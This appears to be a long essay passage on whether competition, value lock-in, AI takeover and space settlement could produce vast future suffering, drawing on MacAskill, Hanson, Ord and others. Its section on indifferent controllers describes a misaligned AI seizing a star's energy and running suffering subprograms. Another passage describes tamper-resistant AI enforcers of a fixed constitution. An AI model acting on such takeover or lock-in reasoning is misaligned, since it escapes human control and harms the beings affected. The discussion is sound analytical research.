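Carl Shulman, whose argument Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite, expects a delay near the bottom of the table. In his version, settlers who want to create happy lives expand at top speed first and build those lives later. Their probes need only a few extra instructions, which might slow them by a trillionth, leaving them a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light years are reachable, so the race would end long before that gap mattered. The instructions also needn't change on the way, since computers can compare copies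 and correct errors far better than genes can.

Buhler replies that preventing suffering, unlike creating happiness, often can't be postponed. If the probes and factories run on programs that can suffer, the suffering happens during the expansion. Settlers who want to avoid a terrible conflict have to plan for it before they meet anyone. They also have more to fear from a fault or a hacker that corrupts their goals. A careful faction could join a faster group and argue for caution from inside, but it would slow the group down, and Buhler expects the other members to push out anyone who argued too hard.

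Shulman's figure of one trillionth includes the burden of carrying instructions but not the time needed to work out what they should be. In the example, if ships travel at nearly the speed of light, waiting ten years before launch would use up the careful group's head start. But people would need to do that research only once, and could do it before any race began. A quick, reliable test for pain in machines would remove much of the handicap. Distance also helps. If the rivals started 100 million light years apart, even a 5% delay would leave the careful group ahead for 2 billion light years. Competition should therefore be most damaging between neighbours within one civilisation, which is also where Buhler expects the most selection if nobody fixes values early.

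Buhler thinks the civilisations that expand fastest may all care little about suffering, whoever founded them. Buhler is very unsure how strong this selection effect is and would like someone to estimate it. If it is strong, it undermines one reason for preferring human survival, given by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, that aliens or a successor species would probably have worse values than humans, by human standards. One reader objected that Buhler's argument requires selection strong enough to give very different civilisations nearly the same values.

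Another reader noted that a universe of settlers indifferent to suffering should contain fewer threats to create it, because such threats work only on someone who minds. Buhler agrees, but points out that accidents and painful labour would remain. In an extreme case, competition might favour settlers who approve of suffering, perhaps because they think pain makes joy more real.

### Patience, openness and a single power

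Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the more general fear that competition will eliminate altruism. Helping others probably came to feel good because, in small tribes, it often benefited the helper's relatives or brought favours in return. Agents who could calculate when cooperation benefits them wouldn't need the feeling. But they could also plan far ahead, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz follow Christiano in expecting competition to reward patience more than selfishness.

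Suppose altruists own 1% of all wealth and reinvest all of their 5% annual return, while everyone else spends part of theirs, so their wealth grows by only 3% a year. After 200 years the altruists would own about a third of the total. Christiano adds that people have never been able to pass on their values exactly. Children form their own, and a charitable foundation gradually takes on the values of the staff it hires. Machine successors could inherit values intact, which would give more influence to those who care most about the distant future.

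This answers the worry about selfishness better than the worry about indifference. A group that wanted to cover the galaxy in monuments could be just as patient as the altruists. If both groups started with equal wealth, and the monument builders' wealth grew by 5% a year while the altruists' grew by 4.5% because they paid for painless workers, the monument builders would be 2.6 times as rich after 200 years. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also report that Tomasik doubts humane values will have much more control over the far future than the mild control they have over the world now.

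A commenter on Buhler's post suggested a different advantage, based on the physicist David Deutsch's argument that a society can keep gaining knowledge only if it tolerates criticism and corrects its mistakes. Such a society might correct its moral mistakes too, and a dogmatic rival would eventually fall behind. The record so far is mixed, because factory farming developed in some of the most open societies in history.

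People could also stop the competition. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think future generations might form a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a world in which a single power or system of cooperation makes the most important decisions. Nobody would then have to neglect digital workers for fear of falling behind. But the outcome would depend on what the singleton valued, and the singleton might not be human.

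### When the controller is an indifferent machine

A *misaligned* AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. It is the main example of an indifferent controller because very few of the goals a machine might end up with have anything to do with suffering. Competition could help produce such an AI. If one developer builds a considerate system and another builds a ruthless one that does the same work for less, many customers will choose the ruthless one. A few careful developers can't prevent that by making their own systems safe.

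MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that an AI takeover probably wouldn't leave an empty universe, because the AI would go on building its own civilisation. Someone who fears vast suffering therefore can't treat a takeover as just another kind of extinction.

Suppose an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems gains control of a star's energy. It builds computers and writes billions of programs to mine metal, repair machines and search for proofs. It trains these programs with signals that mark their errors. Some of the signals might work so much like pain that the programs suffer, and nothing in the AI's goal gives it a reason to find out. If a painful design used a trillionth less energy than a painless one, the AI would choose the painful one. Tomasik thinks advanced AI might run such programs very widely, because profit and power may take precedence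 over pity.

The theorem-prover would adopt painless designs just as readily if they were slightly more efficient, so West's hope in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* that efficient solutions involve no suffering applies to machines as well as to lazy humans. But humans who found that the most efficient design was painful might still choose another. With an indifferent AI, whether there was suffering would depend entirely on which design was most efficient, perhaps for billions of years.

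That makes human control look safer, though it is unclear by how much. Tomasik estimates about a 70% chance that humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than they prevent if they settled space. The estimate leaves out happiness and any compromise between people with different values. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that, on nearly every moral view, settlement guided by human values would be better than settlement by an AI with arbitrary values.

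### How values could become fixed

New technology could remove each of the limits that have kept rulers from controlling the distant future. Rulers died, they couldn't choose the next generation's values, and their institutions eventually stopped doing what they wanted. A common objection to all such worries is that empires fall and creeds change, so the effects of anything people do now, short of extinction, should fade over millions of years. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't rule out permanence, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot.

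MacAskill uses a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. There is real uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run until a lock-in event, after which far fewer outcomes have any serious chance. A society with locked-in values might still change its leaders, fashions and borders many times.

Suppose a world government wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. Engineers design every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to consult the AI when the text is unclear. They store copies of the AI in many places so no single attack can destroy it. As the working copies learn and change, officials reload the original to check that the copies still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and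 Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty similarly if each could inspect the other's machines.

AI this capable may come soon. In 2025, MacAskill cited a Metaculus forecast that gave a 77% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2045. In November 2026, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

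Such a system could enforce a ban on torture as faithfully as a tyrant's wishes. It could also preserve an honest mistake, such as too narrow a definition of suffering, for a million years. Even if the original AI never changed, its interpretations might, because it would have to judge situations its makers never imagined. Nobody has tested whether an AI's reading of a text would stay sensible over even a century.

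Rulers could also last longer. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Rulers who preferred to die could design their successors instead. Citizens of such a dictatorship might sincerely love the regime because its engineers had made them that way, so the dictator would not need to spy on them.

The power to choose other people's values could do damage even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, parents who could choose their children's values might end it. With that power, parents in a slave-owning society could have made sure that none of their children ever questioned slavery.

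People might also lock in their own values. A zealot could make himself unable to doubt his religion, and a party member could prove her loyalty by choosing never to waver. Ordinary people might face pressure to give themselves a permanent horror of whatever their neighbours condemned. Some changes would be self-protecting, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher combined with a wish to keep that wish.

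None of these technologies has to exist when the process starts. A government that can secure its power for 10 years might use that time to find ways to secure it for another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. It works only if better technology keeps reducing the risk of losing power. If a regime has a 10% chance of falling in each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before, it has only a 12% chance of surviving 20 periods, or about 10 million years. If the risk also halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

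He thinks it will. He expects fewer upheavals from new inventions once people have made most of the possible discoveries, and better forecasts should help rulers avoid blunders. Many people would try. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, began in 1209 and killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

People can determine the long-term future without caring about it. Crawford observes that people with short-term aims may reshape institutions for their own benefit, with huge long-term effects. For example, a company that wrote lax rules for digital labour to increase next year's profits could end up setting policy for the next million years.

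MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, but even a much smaller figure would matter if the values that became fixed gave little weight to suffering.

### Why distance would make mistakes last

Space settlement could preserve early advantages even if nobody planned it. MacAskill thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case their first owners could keep them for as long as they liked. A first-come, first-served rule would give most stars to whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while a government auction would give them to whoever was richest. Later owners could trade or give away their stars, but the original division would still affect the final one.

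Space might be divided up early. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it.

Distance also delays correction. Suppose a settlement 1,000 light years away starts using workers who are in agony. The news takes 1,000 years to reach Earth, and a message or a fleet takes at least another 1,000 years to get there. No one on Earth can affect the practice for at least 2,000 years, and the settlers can strengthen their defences in the meantime. If the settlement is in a distant enough galaxy, the expansion of the universe may eventually carry it beyond the reach of any signal. After that, even if people on Earth reflected perfectly and discovered their mistake, they couldn't tell the settlers.

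Better-designed probes could reduce this problem. Shulman suggests instructing them to obey later orders, and MacAskill imagines them building radio telescopes to receive those orders. New moral conclusions could then reach settlers at the speed of light. But the settlers would have to trust whoever sent the orders, and a tyrant who took over Earth or learned to forge its messages could make distant settlements worse.

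### Waiting before anything irreversible

One response to the risk that values become fixed too early is to postpone the decisions that would fix them. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to a low level and keep it there, then spend a long time working out what it ought to do, and only afterwards try to achieve its full potential. He calls the second stage the *long reflection*. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years.

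Hanson argues against a long reflection in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He thinks irreversible change is normal, because many small choices about work, family and technology add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. He thinks a body that prevented such changes for centuries would amount to a world government, since it would have to control far more of life than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics.

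He also doubts that the wait would ever end. People who grew up in a static world of moral debate might come to see it as the proper way to live. If ending the wait required a strong consensus, a small group could block it. For example, if each of 200 governments had an independent 1% chance of refusing, there would be only a 13% chance that all of them would agree.

Ord's proposal is less sweeping than this suggests. He asks only that people be fairly confident about the broad shape of their aims before each bold, possibly irreversible step, such as redesigning human biology. He is also wary of a world government, partly because it might permanently lock in bad values, and would prefer to keep binding international rules to a minimum. Hanson's point about small choices is still a problem for Ord, because rules about bold steps wouldn't stop gradual changes from adding up.

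Preventing only the worst suffering would require fewer restrictions. Someone with that goal could let customs, cities and most technologies change freely, and restrict only the launch of self-copying probes and the creation of huge numbers of minds that might be able to suffer. Inspectors could detect rocket launches more easily than slow changes in attitudes, but they would find it much harder to identify large computers that might be running such minds.

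A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thinks the dispute is really about values. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future with very little of what people now value, and the commenter says Hanson doesn't find it undesirable. Someone who does might accept a good deal of stagnation to avoid it. This difference may explain why Hanson sees less need to wait, but it doesn't answer his prediction that people would find it hard to stop waiting.

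*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (Larks, 2022) warns that restricting physical progress could also damage the reflection itself, by weakening people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. For example, philosophers are unlikely to settle which machines feel pain by discussion alone, and a cautious society might forbid the experiments that could help. A reader of Hanson's post raised another danger, that the ideas best at spreading would win whether or not they were true. Competition between values would then continue within the debate that was supposed to replace it.

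Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* questions whether a long reflection is feasible or worth having. Many people would have to give up benefits now for the distant future, and institutions would need the power to make them do so. Setting up those institutions would itself be a major choice, made before the reflection that was supposed to guide such choices. Stocker also asks why humanity would want to stop if it could happily spend 10,000 years on philosophy.

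The *Long Reflection Reading List* includes a 2022 piece by Magnus Vinding about the division of labour among the criticisms of the long reflection. It is difficult to have people today keep humanity safe and leave moral philosophy to their descendants, because safety measures already depend on moral judgements. Anyone drafting a treaty to limit space settlement has to decide whose interests it protects, and the treaty may leave out digital minds if nobody has thought about them by then. A defender of the long reflection can accept all this and conclude that some of the thinking has to start now.

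MacAskill has since proposed a looser goal. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) introduces the term for a society on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would probably face little existential risk, leave many futures open, allow many moral views to flourish and make its major decisions thoughtfully. It could keep changing, so the proposal avoids some of Hanson's criticism. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopias, which specify the ideal society in advance, and with solving problems one at a time without any larger aim.

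This goal is attractive partly because it is vague, but the vagueness also makes it hard to use. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether the public would be willing to slow down, and how AI companies and everyone else would agree before making irreversible changes. Another reader suggested that society should never settle on a final answer and should always stay open to improvement. That would protect against mistaken certainty, but a society that kept every option open could still create vast suffering. Someone mainly worried about the worst outcomes would want to rule out vast suffering early and leave the other options open.

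Harm can also continue during a pause for reflection. If factory farms went on killing 70 billion land animals a year through a 10,000-year reflection, they would kill 700 trillion. A civilisation could likewise go on harming digital workers while it debated their moral status. For these beings, the protections they get before the reflection starts matter more than how long it lasts.

### Who takes part and who enforces the wait

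Suppose 200 groups could launch self-copying probes, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of launching in any year. The chance that nobody launches is about 82% over a century but about two in a billion over 10,000 years. Self-restraint could therefore be enough to delay launches for a century, but a delay of 10,000 years would require someone with the power to stop every launch.

MacAskill's AI-enforced treaties might prevent early lock-in without a world government. Each major power could have its own machines carry out the same narrow rules and let the others inspect them. But the treaties would rely on the same technology that makes lock-in possible, and any error in the rules would be very hard to correct. An expiry date would help, as long as the enforcing AI couldn't reinterpret it and no single government could extend it. A 50-year wait that governments could renew by a large majority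 would give opponents less reason to cheat than an indefinite one. It would also reverse the veto that worries Hanson, since a minority could block renewal and end the wait, rather than prolong it.

If a reflection process admits only careful and open-minded people, someone must judge who qualifies, and that person gains great power over the result. If it admits everybody, it will include fanatics, who may use it to recruit followers or gain time. The process could let fanatics speak but deny everyone, including the majority, the right to propose torture. Animals and many digital minds would need representatives who can vote or veto proposals as well as speak.

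The people who enforce the wait would also live through it, perhaps with very long lives and control of the most powerful weapons, and they might come to enjoy their position. Stocker's question about why humanity would want to stop applies to them most of all. Rotating the job among rivals would make this less likely, though rivals who share a comfortable arrangement can also learn to cooperate to keep it.

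A series of short delays may be more achievable than one long pause. Governments could postpone particular steps, such as claims to distant stars, and review each decision as they learned more. Even Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, endorses MacAskill's call for more experiments with policies and institutions. Smaller trials would also show, before a galaxy's future depends on it, whether anyone can keep a promise to wait.

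### Signs that early conditions matter less than feared

Ordinary business could provide some of the evidence. If companies that tested their AI systems for signs of suffering grew as fast as companies that didn't, the handicap Buhler describes would look small. It would look smaller still if the cheapest and fastest systems turned out to have nothing resembling pain. Competition would then do little harm to groups that cared about suffering, and even an AI indifferent to suffering might fill the galaxies with machines that felt nothing.

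Future political events will provide evidence for or against MacAskill's account of escape velocity. If governments with the best surveillance and the most obedient machines kept falling about as often as others, power would be harder to preserve than he fears. The same would be true if AI systems trained to enforce a fixed set of rules gradually came to interpret them differently, despite regular comparisons with the original. In space, early claims would matter less if late arrivals could easily buy stars or take them by force, although lasting ease of conquest would create other dangers.

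Researchers could also give hundreds of simulated communities of AI agents different founding rules, let them argue, trade and replace their members over many generations, and see whether the communities became more alike. The researchers would have to use agents that almost certainly couldn't suffer, to avoid causing the harm they were studying. If communities that began with cruel or careless rules usually came to protect the powerless, early mistakes would be less worrying. If all the communities became equally indifferent, starting points would matter less because all of them led to a bad outcome.
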